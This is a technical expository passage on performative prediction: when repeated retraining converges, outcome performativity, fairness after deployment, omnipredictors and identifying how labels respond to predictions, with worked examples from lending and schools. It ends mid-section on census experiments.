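The proof compares the results of deploying two different models, θ and φ. Retraining on the data collected after each deployment gives the models G(θ) and G(φ), respectively.

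1. G(φ) minimizes the loss on D(φ), so the average gradient at that point is zero on D(φ).
2. D(θ) is within ε‖θ − φ‖ of D(φ). By smoothness, the average gradient at the same point on D(θ) is at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. By strong convexity, a point with a gradient of size g is within g/γ of the minimum. The minimum on D(θ) is G(θ), so ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models shrinks the distance between them to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to a single model that further retraining does not change.

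For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε = 0.25. The distance to the stable point shrinks to a quarter with each retraining, from 0.267 to 0.067 to 0.017. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better rate is possible for plain retraining under these assumptions.

When the response is weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. For the coin with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.133. Finding the optimum can still be hard. Even when ε < γ/β, the performative risk can be concave in θ, so methods that assume convexity may fail.

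The theorem assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution before each retraining, but real learners have only samples. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that adjusts its model slightly after each example and deploys the new version immediately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under the same condition on ε and with suitable step sizes, the expected squared distance to the stable point still falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. Each example affects the model that shapes the next, so the examples are not independent, but the proof requires only that, given the current model, the next example is a fresh draw from D(θ).

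### What can fail beyond the condition

Each assumption matters, as some small examples from Perdomo and colleagues show:

- The response is too strong. Let the outcome be exactly 1 + εθ and the loss (Y − θ)², so that retraining gives θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t. At ε = 1 there is no stable point. Above 1 there is one, but retraining from anywhere else moves away from it without limit.
- The response is abrupt. If the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, although θ = ½ is optimal.
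- The loss is convex but not strongly convex. With the loss βYθ, the outcome εθ, and θ between −1 and 1, retraining jumps between the two ends, however small ε is.

The condition guarantees convergence for every problem that meets it, but retraining can also converge when the condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 borrowers, letting applicants adjust three of their ten features to look safer. They also tested a version of retraining that takes a single gradient step per deployment. It converged when applicants responded weakly, even though no value of ε they tried satisfied the theory's condition for that method.

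Stronger responses are the subject of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time is μ times the video's quality plus ε times the prediction, and the model predicts θ times the quality. Retraining then follows the coin's rule, θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, and converges only if ε is between −1 and 1. Adding a penalty for large predictions (regularization) changes the rule to

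θ_{t+1} = (μ + εθ_t)/(1 + δ)

where δ is the strength of the penalty. This converges whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ.

With ε = 2 and no penalty, the only stable point is θ = −μ, which ranks the videos in reverse order, and retraining moves away from it. With a penalty of δ = 4, retraining converges to θ = μ/3, where the predicted watch times are too low but the videos are in the right order. In this model, regularized retraining therefore recovers the ranking by quality even when the platform has more influence than quality does.

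Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the coin example, the first update is 0.2 and the second is 0.05, so ε = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The learner can then calculate the stable point without further retraining. This works only if μ and ε stay constant, so outside drift would distort the estimate.

Missing labels are a separate problem. A lender sees no outcomes for the applicants it refuses, so it observes only part of D(θ). Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on cases with observed labels can undermine the guarantee of convergence. They propose training for the worst case within a confidence interval for each missing label's probability. If the labels do not respond too sharply, data on previously accepted applicants can narrow these intervals over time.

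### Windows that mix data from different models

Examples become outdated here only when the learner replaces the model that produced them, whereas in classical theory they become outdated as the world changes. If the lender keeps one model for a year, all the year's data come from one distribution, and using more of them only reduces noise. If it deploys a new model every month, a year's data mix twelve distributions, and the mixture may not match what any single model would produce.

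ε-sensitivity bounds the distance between the window's mixture and the current distribution by ε times the average distance between the current model and the models that produced the examples. This bound replaces the classical drift error mΔ, which grows with the window length m. The learner can keep the bound small by making small updates, or reduce it to zero by waiting until the window contains only data from the current model.

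Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish greedy deployment, which releases the model after every update, from lazy deployment, which collects more data before each release. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more examples. It converges faster when the deployed model strongly affects the data, while greedy deployment works well when the effect is weak.

A learner may also deliberately combine data from several past models. Khorsandi and colleagues show that this does not change which models are stable, because once the model stops changing, every new example comes from the same distribution and the old data drop out of the window. But it can affect the speed of convergence. In their credit-scoring simulation, using the last two deployments instead of one nearly halved the jump in loss after each early deployment, and lengthening the window further gave diminishing improvements. They also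 prove that, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, no mixture of past data can guarantee a convergence factor below half of εβ/γ.

Whether old data help depends on the direction of the feedback. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, older data slow convergence. Retraining on the last two deployments gives 0.2, 0.225 and 0.253, while plain retraining gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. When predictions are self-defeating, plain retraining overshoots and averaging dampens the swings. With ε = −0.8, the distance to the stable point shrinks by 20 per cent per round with plain retraining, and by about 37 per cent on average with a window of two.

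Keeping all past training data can greatly slow a model's convergence to the real distribution. Hardt analyses a language model that its developer repeatedly retrains on a mixture of real text and text the model has generated. If half of each new training set is real and the developer discards older data, the model's distance from the real distribution halves every round and falls below a tenth of its initial value in four rounds. If the developer instead adds the same mixture to a growing pool, the distance after t rounds falls only in proportion to 1/√t. Reducing it to a tenth then takes about 127 rounds if the initial pool is as large as each later addition.

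### When past deployments leave a trace

A distribution map describes the data after people have finished reacting. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this may take hours for traffic, but years for loans, since applicants only gradually learn how a model treats them. Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced stateful performative prediction, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution Q:

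Q_t = Tr(θ_t, Q_{t−1})

Tr is the transition map. In a simple version, a share 1 − λ of the population responds to the current model each round, and the rest stays as it was:

Q_t = λQ_{t−1} + (1 − λ)D(θ_t)

The drift no longer stops as soon as the learner stops updating. Suppose λ = 0.8, and the coin's learner changes θ from 0 to 0.2 and then keeps it there. The probability that Y = 1 when X = 1 rises gradually from 70 per cent towards 75 per cent, reaching 71 per cent after one round and about 74.5 per cent after ten.

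Stability now requires a distribution that stays the same while the model is in use, and a model that is the best fit to that distribution. For the coin with λ = 0.8, retraining every round leads to the same stable model as before, but the remaining distance to it shrinks by only 15 per cent per round instead of 75. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges in stateful settings too, under a more general sensitivity condition.

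The optimal model in this setting is the one with the lowest risk on the distribution that would result from deploying it indefinitely. It may perform worse than another model until the population has adapted.

In stateful models, drift is still endogenous because, as Lee and Zrnic point out, past deployments fully determine the environment. Adding outside drift would make the stable and optimal models change over time.

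### What the surveys treat as settled

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat it as established that retraining converges when the data respond weakly and smoothly enough to the deployed model. They list versions of the result for competing learners, reinforcement learning and generative models trained on their own output, each with its own condition on how the data respond.

In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the difference between stability and optimality as settled. In general, neither implies the other. A learner can check that a model is stable using only data from that model's deployment, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform after deployment.

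It is much less clear how strongly real populations respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, because collecting one would mean deploying many models and waiting for people to react to each. Most experiments take a fixed dataset and add an invented response, so they test the theory's reasoning but cannot show whether ε is small enough in practice. Hardt argues that real models often influence their data too much for the effect to be treated as a small error.

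## What stays fixed when only the labels respond to predictions?

A distribution map can describe any response to a deployed model, whether the applicants change, the defaults change, or both. This generality makes the performatively optimal model hard to find. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) therefore studies a narrower case, outcome performativity, in which predictions change the outcomes Y but not the distribution of the features X.

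One example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to predict which students will graduate. A student with a poor forecast may get extra help and graduate after all. The forecast affects the student's chance of graduating, but it cannot change the test scores it was based on.

### Two fixed parts

Under outcome performativity, each case arises in three steps:

1. The features x come from a fixed distribution P(X).
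2. The deployed model gives a prediction ŷ.
3. The outcome y comes from a distribution that depends on x and ŷ.

The rule in step 3 is the response mechanism, the distribution of Y given features x and a prediction ŷ set by intervention. "Set by intervention" means that someone assigns the prediction, whatever the features would suggest. The mean of this distribution is

M_Y(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

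where "do" marks the intervention. If Y is either 0 or 1, M_Y is the probability that Y = 1.

Suppose the lender rates each applicant as low-risk or high-risk and adds a surcharge for high-risk applicants. Its response mechanism might be these default rates:

| | Rated low-risk | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 5% | 8% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% |

The lender's choice of model determines which cells apply, but the numbers in the cells stay the same. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang write this as

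P(Y|X) = ∫ P(Y | X, ŷ) P(ŷ | X) dŷ

The first factor is the response mechanism and the second is the deployed model. If the lender rates all self-employed applicants as low-risk, 20 per cent of them default. If it rates a random half of them as high-risk, 25 per cent default. The relation between features and labels therefore depends on both the response mechanism, which is fixed, and the model, which the lender controls.

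The formula also implies that an applicant's outcome depends on the model only through that applicant's own prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this property "locality".

### What follows from a fixed P(X)

The share of cases that any given classifier h labels positive depends only on h and P(X), so it is the same whichever model the lender deploys. The same is true of the probability that two given classifiers disagree, Pr[h(X) ≠ g(X)]. A new model may rate more applicants as high-risk than the old one did, but the lender can calculate the difference in advance from applications alone.

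The share of applicants whom two classifiers rate differently also limits the drift from replacing one with the other. Default rates can change only among those applicants, so if the classifiers disagree on 20 per cent of applicants, the switch changes the overall default rate by at most 20 percentage points. The learner can therefore calculate this limit before each deployment, and keep the drift small by changing few predictions.

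Much else can change. Suppose the lender first rates everyone as low-risk and then starts rating the self-employed as high-risk. Meanwhile, an analyst keeps a private forecast that doesn't affect anyone's interest rate: 5 per cent for salaried applicants and 20 per cent for self-employed ones.

| Quantity | Everyone rated low-risk | Self-employed rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are self-employed, from P(X) | 20% | 20% |
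| Default rate among the self-employed, from P(Y\|X) | 20% | 30% |
| Overall default rate, from P(Y) | 8% | 10% |
| Share of defaulters who are self-employed, from P(X\|Y) | 50% | 60% |
| Best forecast for the self-employed | 20% | 30% |
| Expected squared error of the analyst's forecast | 0.070 | 0.082 |

The analyst's forecast is also no longer calibrated. If it were, 20 per cent of the cases it gives a 20 per cent chance would have the outcome, but after the change 30 per cent of them do.

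*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because deploying it did not change the data. If 20 per cent of patients with a score of 20 per cent had the outcome before doctors used the model, and 20 per cent still do, then using it has made no difference to them on average.

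The same paper shows that a model can still have good discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, when its deployment harms patients. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and those patients do worse as a result, the ranking still looks right.

### What separates this from classical drift

P(X) stays fixed under outcome performativity, but it also stays fixed in Helmbold and Long's classical model, so a fixed P(X) does not show that the learner is causing the drift. Under outcome performativity, the distribution of labels for x depends on the prediction, so it changes between rounds only if the deployed model changes. If the lender goes back to last year's model, last year's default rates return, whereas going back to an old hypothesis in the classical model does not bring back the old target.

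Outcome performativity is also easy to confuse with other settings in which labels and features come apart:

| Setting | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | What stays fixed | Does the true outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome performativity | Fixed | Moves with the deployed model | The response mechanism | Yes |
| Strategic classification | Moves with the deployed model | Often assumed fixed | The relation of labels to features, or each person's label | Not if each person keeps their label |
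| Label shift | Usually moves | Usually moves | P(X\|Y) | Yes, in its overall frequency |
| Classical target drift | Fixed | Moves with time | The limit on the speed of drift | Yes |
| Replayed labels | Fixed if cases come from one distribution | Moves in the records | The true labelling rule | No, only its record |

The last row refers to the replay setting of Dmitriev and colleagues, where a recorded label may be one of the learner's old predictions. For example, the lender's database may list an applicant as a defaulter even though they repaid the loan. Under outcome performativity, by contrast, the prediction can cause the applicant to default.

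In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang describe this as the complement of the case where only the labels respond, because P(X) responds and P(Y|X) is assumed to remain stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead formalize it as people changing their features but keeping their labels, which can conflict with the assumption that P(Y|X) is stable.

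Suppose half of the self-employed applicants arrange to appear as salaried, so that 90 per cent of applicants now look salaried. If their risk stays at 20 per cent, the default rate among apparently salaried applicants rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent, so P(Y|X) changes. If they have instead found steady jobs that lower their risk to 5 per cent, P(Y|X) stays the same, but some true outcomes change and the overall default rate falls from 8 to 6.5 per cent. The result depends on whether the feature causes the outcome or merely indicates it.

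### The cost of changing the model

When predictions are numbers such as 0.7, almost any update changes all of them slightly, so counting disagreements says little. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang instead measure the distance between two deployed models by their mean squared difference in predictions:

d² = E[(f_old(X) − f_new(X))²]

Their Proposition 1 concerns a forecast that fits the data from the old model best. It bounds how much the forecast's expected loss rises once the new model is in use. The assumptions are:

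- The features come from a fixed distribution, and both deployed models are deterministic.
- The outcome is Y = g₁(X) + αŶ plus noise with mean zero, so predictions have a linear effect of strength α.
- The class of forecasts contains the best one for the old data. The proof takes this to mean that its loss there is zero.
- The curvature of the loss lies between two positive constants, m and M.

The rise in loss is then between (m/2)α²d² and (M/2)α²d². For squared loss, m and M are both 2, so the rise is exactly α²d².

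Under squared loss, the best forecast on the old data is g₁(x) + αf_old(x). Under the new model, the average outcome is g₁(x) + αf_new(x). The forecast is therefore off by α times the difference between the two predictions, which adds α²d² to the expected squared error. The noise adds its variance to the error both before and after the change. If that variance is constant, it cancels in the difference between the two losses, and the result holds even though the loss on the old data is above zero.

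The biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues tests this last condition. Outcomes are 0 or 1, and α equals the coin's ε, which is 0.25. Moving from θ = 0 to θ = 0.4 changes every prediction by 0.4, so d² = 0.16 and α²d² = 0.01. On the old data, the best forecast of the probability that Y = 1 is 70 per cent when X = 1 and 30 per cent when X = −1.

| | θ = 0 deployed | θ = 0.4 deployed |
|---|---|---|
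| Actual share with Y = 1 when X = 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Loss of the old forecast | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Excess over the lowest possible loss | 0 | 0.01 |

The excess is 0.01, as predicted, yet the loss itself falls by 0.04 when the proposition says it should rise. The reason is that a yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so a change in the average outcome also changes the noise. Here the outcomes become easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.05 and outweighs the 0.01. For yes/no labels with a linear response, the correct statement is

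change in loss = α²d² + change in the average variance of the outcome

A team that watches only the model's loss would conclude that the old forecast had improved, although it is now wrong by 10 percentage points in every case.

By contrast, the lender's loss, measured as the squared error of the analyst's forecast, rises by 0.012. Only 0.002 of this comes from forecasting a 20 per cent default rate for the self-employed when their rate is now 30 per cent. The other 0.01 arises because their defaults have become less predictable. Retraining the forecast can remove only the 0.002.

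Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also ran simulations on US census income data, with an invented linear response to predictions. The error of a model that left out the effect of predictions grew with α, as the proposition implies. The simulated outcomes had normally distributed noise of constant variance, so these runs could not show the exception for yes/no labels.

### What common tools miss

Many monitoring systems detect drift by comparing recent features with those in the training data, since features are available immediately and labels may take years to arrive. Under outcome performativity, the two feature distributions are equal, so these systems cannot detect the shift and any alarm they raise is false. Monitoring how often the deployed model gives each prediction does not help either, because those frequencies also depend only on P(X) until the model changes.

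A standard correction for covariate shift fails for the same reason. It weights each training example by P_new(x)/P_old(x), so cases that have become more common count more. When P(X) is fixed, every weight is 1 and the correction leaves the model unchanged.

The correction can work if the learner records each prediction and treats it as another feature. A new model changes how often each pair (x, ŷ) occurs, but the response mechanism, P(Y | X, ŷ), stays the same. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that this turns concept drift into covariate shift. A separate problem is that past data may not contain enough different predictions for similar cases.

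Retraining on features and labels alone is also risky. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which naive updating made models worse under outcome performativity, and describes this as especially relevant to health care. The hospital's readmission model is an example.

### Fairness after deployment

Whether a model treats groups equally can also change after deployment. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, study a model that informs a yes/no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. They assume that only the lender's decisions change and that the applicants stay the same, including how each would fare with and without the loan.

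Some fairness criteria survive this. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the same share of positive predictions. Since it does not involve outcomes, a model that meets it in training still meets it in use. Other criteria compare predictions with outcomes:

- Equality of predictive values requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group, and likewise a negative one.
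- Equalized odds requires that the groups have equal rates of false positives and of false negatives.

Both can fail after deployment if the model changes decisions more for one group than for another.

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30 per cent of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the figure to about 81 per cent. At first, lenders approve 30 per cent of low-income applicants in both groups. The model predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners, which is correct for 55 per cent of them in each group.

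Suppose lenders then use the model to find people who need help, and approve 80 per cent of the low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group. About 71 per cent of all low-income applicants in that group now become homeowners, so the negative prediction is right for only 29 per cent. In the other group it is still right for 55 per cent. The model has become unfair by the equal predictive values criterion because the loans helped the disadvantaged group.

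In the second example, lenders approve more applicants from that group who have positive predictions. The model's error rates for the group fall, so it becomes more accurate overall but no longer satisfies equalized odds.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual criteria, which compare predictions with what would have happened under one fixed decision, such as refusing the loan. Under their assumptions, a model that meets these criteria before deployment still meets them afterward, because the outcome without a loan does not depend on who gets one. But the lender cannot observe that outcome for people who did get a loan, so it has to be estimated.

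### One predictor for many goals

A fixed response mechanism also makes the performatively optimal model easier to describe. Because each outcome depends only on that case's features and prediction, the learner can choose the best prediction for each x separately:

f*(x) = the ŷ that minimizes E[loss(x, ŷ, Y)], with Y drawn from the response mechanism at (x, ŷ)

No other rule can do better on any x, so none can do better on average, whatever P(X) is. This argument requires locality, because otherwise a change in one person's prediction could alter someone else's outcome.

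The loss can express different goals. Squared error rewards accurate forecasts. The loss 1 − y ignores accuracy and rewards steering outcomes towards 1. For the coin, when X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.575 + 0.25ŷ, and this one formula gives the best prediction for each goal:

| Goal | Loss | Best prediction when X = 1 | Resulting share with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | (y − ŷ)² | 90% | 80% |
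| As many 1s as possible | 1 − y | 100% | 82.5% |
| As few 1s as possible | y | 0% | 57.5% |

The first row is the optimal model from the earlier analysis of the coin, which required minimizing the performative risk over all θ.

Real response mechanisms may be far too complex to learn or even to write down. Kim and Perdomo show that a learner can choose good decision rules without learning the full mechanism, by using a performative omnipredictor. This is a single model p̃(x, ŷ) of the probability that Y = 1. For every loss in a chosen collection, the decision rule that looks best according to p̃ has a performative risk within ε of that of the best rule in a chosen class H. Here ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the coin's ε.

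Omnipredictors provably exist for any collection of bounded losses if the number of possible predictions is finite. Their size depends on the complexity of the losses and of the rules in H, the number of possible predictions, and 1/ε², but not on the complexity of the true response mechanism.

The proof asks p̃ to pass two sets of tests. For every loss in the collection, the expected loss calculated from p̃ must be within ε of the real one, both for each rule in H and for the rule that p̃ itself recommends. Then, for any rule h in H:

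1. The real loss of the recommended rule is at most its calculated loss plus ε.
2. Its calculated loss is no higher than that of h, because it is the best rule according to p̃.
3. The calculated loss of h is at most its real loss plus ε.

The recommended rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than h. This bound holds even if p̃ is inaccurate for some x and ŷ.

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm builds such a model by starting with p̃ = ½ everywhere, then repeatedly finding a failed test and adjusting p̃ to correct it. Each correction brings p̃ closer to the true mechanism by at least a fixed amount, so the algorithm must eventually stop. With two possible predictions, losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, it makes at most 800 corrections. The version they analyse needs data in which predictions were assigned at random.

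Ordinary model fitting can produce a model that fails these tests. In one of Kim and Perdomo's examples, x and ŷ are each +1 or −1, and the probability that Y = 1 is ½ + βxŷ, where β is a positive constant. If the predictions are random, neither x nor ŷ alone is correlated with Y. Logistic regression on x and ŷ therefore gives ½ in every case, which is useless for choosing a prediction. That model would fail the tests because it gives the wrong expected outcome for the rule "predict x".

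Because P(X) is fixed, these tests compare the rules' average losses over the same population, and one dataset can be used to judge every rule. If deploying a rule changed who applied, the learner would also need to know which applicants each rule would attract, and p̃ doesn't contain that information.

Outside changes in P(X) are less of a problem. Kim and Perdomo extend the guarantee to a family of populations, as long as the learner specifies the family during training and the shifts do not depend on its predictions. The algorithm then tests losses weighted by the ratio of each x's new frequency to its old one. If the share of self-employed applicants might rise from 20 to 50 per cent, the largest weight is 2.5, and the bound on the number of corrections grows by a factor of 2.5², or 6.25. The trained omnipredictor works for any population in the family without anyone specifying which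 one.

These results apply to learning from a dataset collected beforehand. In online learning, later features may depend on earlier predictions, and *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) lists performative omniprediction in that setting as an open problem.

### When the features respond too

The assumption that P(X) is fixed fails if rejected or surcharged applicants stop applying. Suppose the lender's surcharge raises the default rate among self-employed applicants to 30 per cent and drives half of them away. They now make up 11 per cent of applicants, and the overall default rate is 7.8 per cent, down from 8 per cent before the surcharge. Every self-employed applicant who stayed is more likely to default, but the lender might conclude from the overall rate that the surcharge had reduced risk.

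In this example, the response mechanism still holds among applicants. It would not hold if the safest borrowers left first, perhaps because other lenders offered them better rates. The remaining self-employed applicants would then be riskier than before at any given interest rate, so P(Y | X, ŷ) among the lender's applicants would also change.

The assumption that P(X) stays fixed can also fail over time. A forecast cannot change a student's past test scores, but the help that follows may raise next year's scores, which next year's model will use as features. Likewise, a default becomes part of the borrower's credit history. P(X) may therefore stay fixed for one group of people over one round of predictions but change when the same people are assessed again.

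Locality can fail even if the features stay the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school's resources are limited, so help for one student may mean less for another. If a school can tutor 100 students and its model flags 200, a flagged student can expect less help than if the model had flagged 100. The effect of a prediction then depends on the whole model, so no single table of x and ŷ can describe it. Kehrenberg and colleagues also give the example of car navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on the routes that other drivers receive.

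Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang analyse a simple form of this spillover, in which each person's outcome rises by α times their own prediction and by β times the average prediction among their neighbours. Raising one person's prediction by 1 raises that person's outcome by α, but raising everyone's prediction by 1 raises it by α + β. A trial that changes predictions for a few isolated people would therefore underestimate the effect of deploying a new model.

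The lender can also break the assumption by changing how it uses the model. The response mechanism has two steps, in which the prediction affects the interest rate and the rate affects the chance of default. If the lender doubles the surcharge for a high-risk rating, the same prediction leads to more defaults, even though borrowers respond to any given rate as they did before. Recording the interest rate along with the prediction would let the lender separate the two steps.

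Kim and Perdomo exclude strategic classification from their framework because its features respond to predictions. They write that if predictions affect both the features x and the labels y, it is not obvious which property of the world a learner could treat as fixed, and they leave the question open.

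## Can past data show how labels would respond to a new model?

A lender that knew its response mechanism could predict the effect of any model before deploying it. In the earlier table, 5 per cent of salaried applicants default when rated low-risk and 8 per cent when rated high-risk. For self-employed applicants, the rates are 20 and 30 per cent. Suppose the lender has only ever surcharged the self-employed, with an overall default rate of 10 per cent, and is considering surcharging everyone. It can use the table to find the default rate for each applicant's features and new rating, which gives a predicted overall rate of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4 per cent.

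In general, the learner calculates M_Y(x, f_new(x)) for each x, where f_new is the new model, and averages the results over P(X). It cannot use P(Y|X) instead, because P(Y|X) changes with every deployment.

This lender's records contain only salaried applicants rated low-risk and self-employed applicants rated high-risk, which are two of the four possible combinations of employment type and rating. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines when such records are enough to infer the labels for the other two.

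### Why one deterministic model is not enough

A quantity is identifiable if, given the assumptions, only one value of it would fit an unlimited number of examples. Most deployed models are deterministic, so each set of features x appears in the records with only one prediction ŷ.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show the consequence by comparing two functions. One is the true mechanism, M_Y(x, ŷ). The other ignores its second input and always returns the outcome under the old model f:

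h(x, ŷ) = M_Y(x, f(x))

In the old data ŷ always equals f(x), so M_Y and h agree on every case, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. But they give different default rates for self-employed applicants under the new model. Without the surcharge, the rate is 20 per cent under M_Y and 30 per cent under h, which gives 30 per cent with or without it. M_Y is therefore not identifiable from a single deterministic model without further assumptions, as long as predictions affect outcomes and can take more than one value.

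The problem resembles a linear regression on two perfectly correlated regressors (input variables), where the data determine only their combined effect. The coin example has the same ambiguity. With θ = 0.2 deployed, the probability that Y = 1 is ½ + (μ + 0.2ε)X. The data show that μ + 0.2ε is 0.25, but many pairs of values give that sum:

| Effect of the feature, μ | Effect of the prediction, ε | Share with Y = 1 when X = 1, at θ = 0.2 | The same share at θ = 0.4 |
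|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 (true value) | 0.25 (true value) | 75% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 75% | 100% |

Data from a second deployment would determine both μ and ε here. At θ = 0 the share is 70 per cent, so μ must be 0.2, and ε can then be calculated. Drift from an outside cause between the deployments, such as a recession, would distort the result, as it would Hardt's estimate from successive models.

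### Randomized predictions

If the deployed model makes some predictions at random, similar applicants get different predictions, and the learner can compare their outcomes. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the model rates a random tenth of them as low-risk. On average, 40 of those 200 (20 per cent) default, compared with 540 of the other 1,800 (30 per cent). The difference of 10 percentage points estimates the effect of the rating, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points.

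This approach requires output overlap, which means that for every x, the old model must have given each prediction that the new model might give with positive probability. The lender's trial meets this condition for a model that removes the surcharge from the self-employed, but not for one that surcharges salaried applicants, because none of them were rated high-risk.

When predictions are numbers, the learner can add random noise to them, as some systems already do for differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. Noise that can take any value gives overlap with every possible model, but noise within narrow limits gives overlap only with models whose predictions are close to the old ones.

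Useful randomness can also enter before or after the prediction. A student's test score depends partly on luck, so equally able students may get different forecasts. Using this variation to estimate a forecast's effect requires knowing how the measurement errors are distributed. If the prediction affects the outcome only through a later decision, randomness in that decision is enough to estimate the effect.

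### A deployed model more complex than the true relation

Even a deterministic model can reveal its own effect if it has a shape that the direct effect of the features cannot have. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang give an example in which the average outcome is αx + βŷ, with α and β unknown, and the deployed model is quadratic:

f(x) = γx² + ξx

The learner knows that both effects are linear, so it fits a function α′x + β′ŷ. To match the data, this function must have the same coefficients of x and x² as the true outcome:

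α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ

β′γ = βγ

If γ > 0, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α. If γ = 0, the second equation places no constraint on the parameters, and the first determines only the sum.

For instance, let α = 2, β = 0.5 and f(x) = x² + x. The average outcome is then 2.5x + 0.5x². The x² term can only come from the prediction, so the learner concludes that β is 0.5 and α is 2.

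The general result assumes that the direct effect of the features and the effect of the prediction add up, and that the prediction's effect is linear. It also assumes that the direct effect belongs to a known class of functions closed under addition, such as all linear functions, and that no function in this class is proportional to the deployed model. The paper calls a deployed model that meets this last condition overparameterized, though the word more commonly describes a model with more parameters than training examples.

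The data cannot confirm that the direct effect belongs to the assumed class. Suppose the direct effect in the example is 2x + 0.3x². The average outcome becomes 2.5x + 0.8x², and a learner that assumes a linear direct effect attributes the entire x² term to the prediction. It estimates β as 0.8 instead of 0.5, yet its model fits the old data perfectly.

Retraining can also remove the extra complexity. Write g₁(x) for the direct effect. If the lender has retrained until its predictions equal the average outcome for every x, then f(x) = g₁(x) + βf(x), so

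f(x) = g₁(x)/(1 − β)

The deployed model is now proportional to the direct effect, which the assumption rules out. This approach therefore works only if the deployed model is somewhat wrong, and a learner that has reached a stable model of this kind can no longer use it.

### Predictions that jump at a cutoff

Many models produce a category, such as low-risk or high-risk, or a score that an institution compares with a cutoff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says such thresholds are widely used to inform decisions. Loan applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost alike but get different ratings, so a jump in default rates at the cutoff must come from the rating. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

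Suppose the lender rates applicants as high-risk if their debt exceeds half their income. If the default rate climbs smoothly to 14 per cent just below the cutoff and starts at 20 per cent just above it, the rating raises the default rate by 6 percentage points at the cutoff.

The lender needs a stronger assumption to say anything about applicants far from the cutoff. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that M_Y is identifiable everywhere if the features are continuous, the model gives at least two distinct predictions, and the average outcome has the form g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ), with g₁ smooth. The rating then has the same effect on everyone, so the 6 points apply at any level of debt. The lender's original table violates this assumption, since a high-risk rating adds 3 points for salaried applicants and 10 for the self-employed. When the assumption fails, the jump measures the effect only for people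 near the cutoff.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each student's chance of graduating on time, adds a margin of about 0.03, and labels the student high-risk if the result is below 0.785. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares students within 0.01 of this cutoff. It estimates that labelling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect.

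The study had scores and graduation records for about 215,000 students, but only 1,888 were close enough to the cutoff to be included in this estimate. Even a large dataset may contain few of the comparisons needed to identify M_Y.

Cutoffs can also involve several variables at once. In *Algorithm as Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2024) develop an estimator for such cases and for algorithms that are partly random. They apply it to the rules that allocated US pandemic relief money to hospitals.

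### The Census experiments

When M_Y is identifiable, ordinary supervised learning can find it. The learner records each prediction and trains a second model, or meta-model, to predict y from x and ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call this "predicting from predictions". With unlimited data, the meta-model with the lowest squared error equals M_Y, provided its function class contains M_Y and satisfies the assumptions that make M_Y identifiable.

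Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested the method in the census simulations mentioned earlier, which used 2018 records of 195,665 people in California. The features, such as age, occupation and education, were real, but the response to predictions was simulated:

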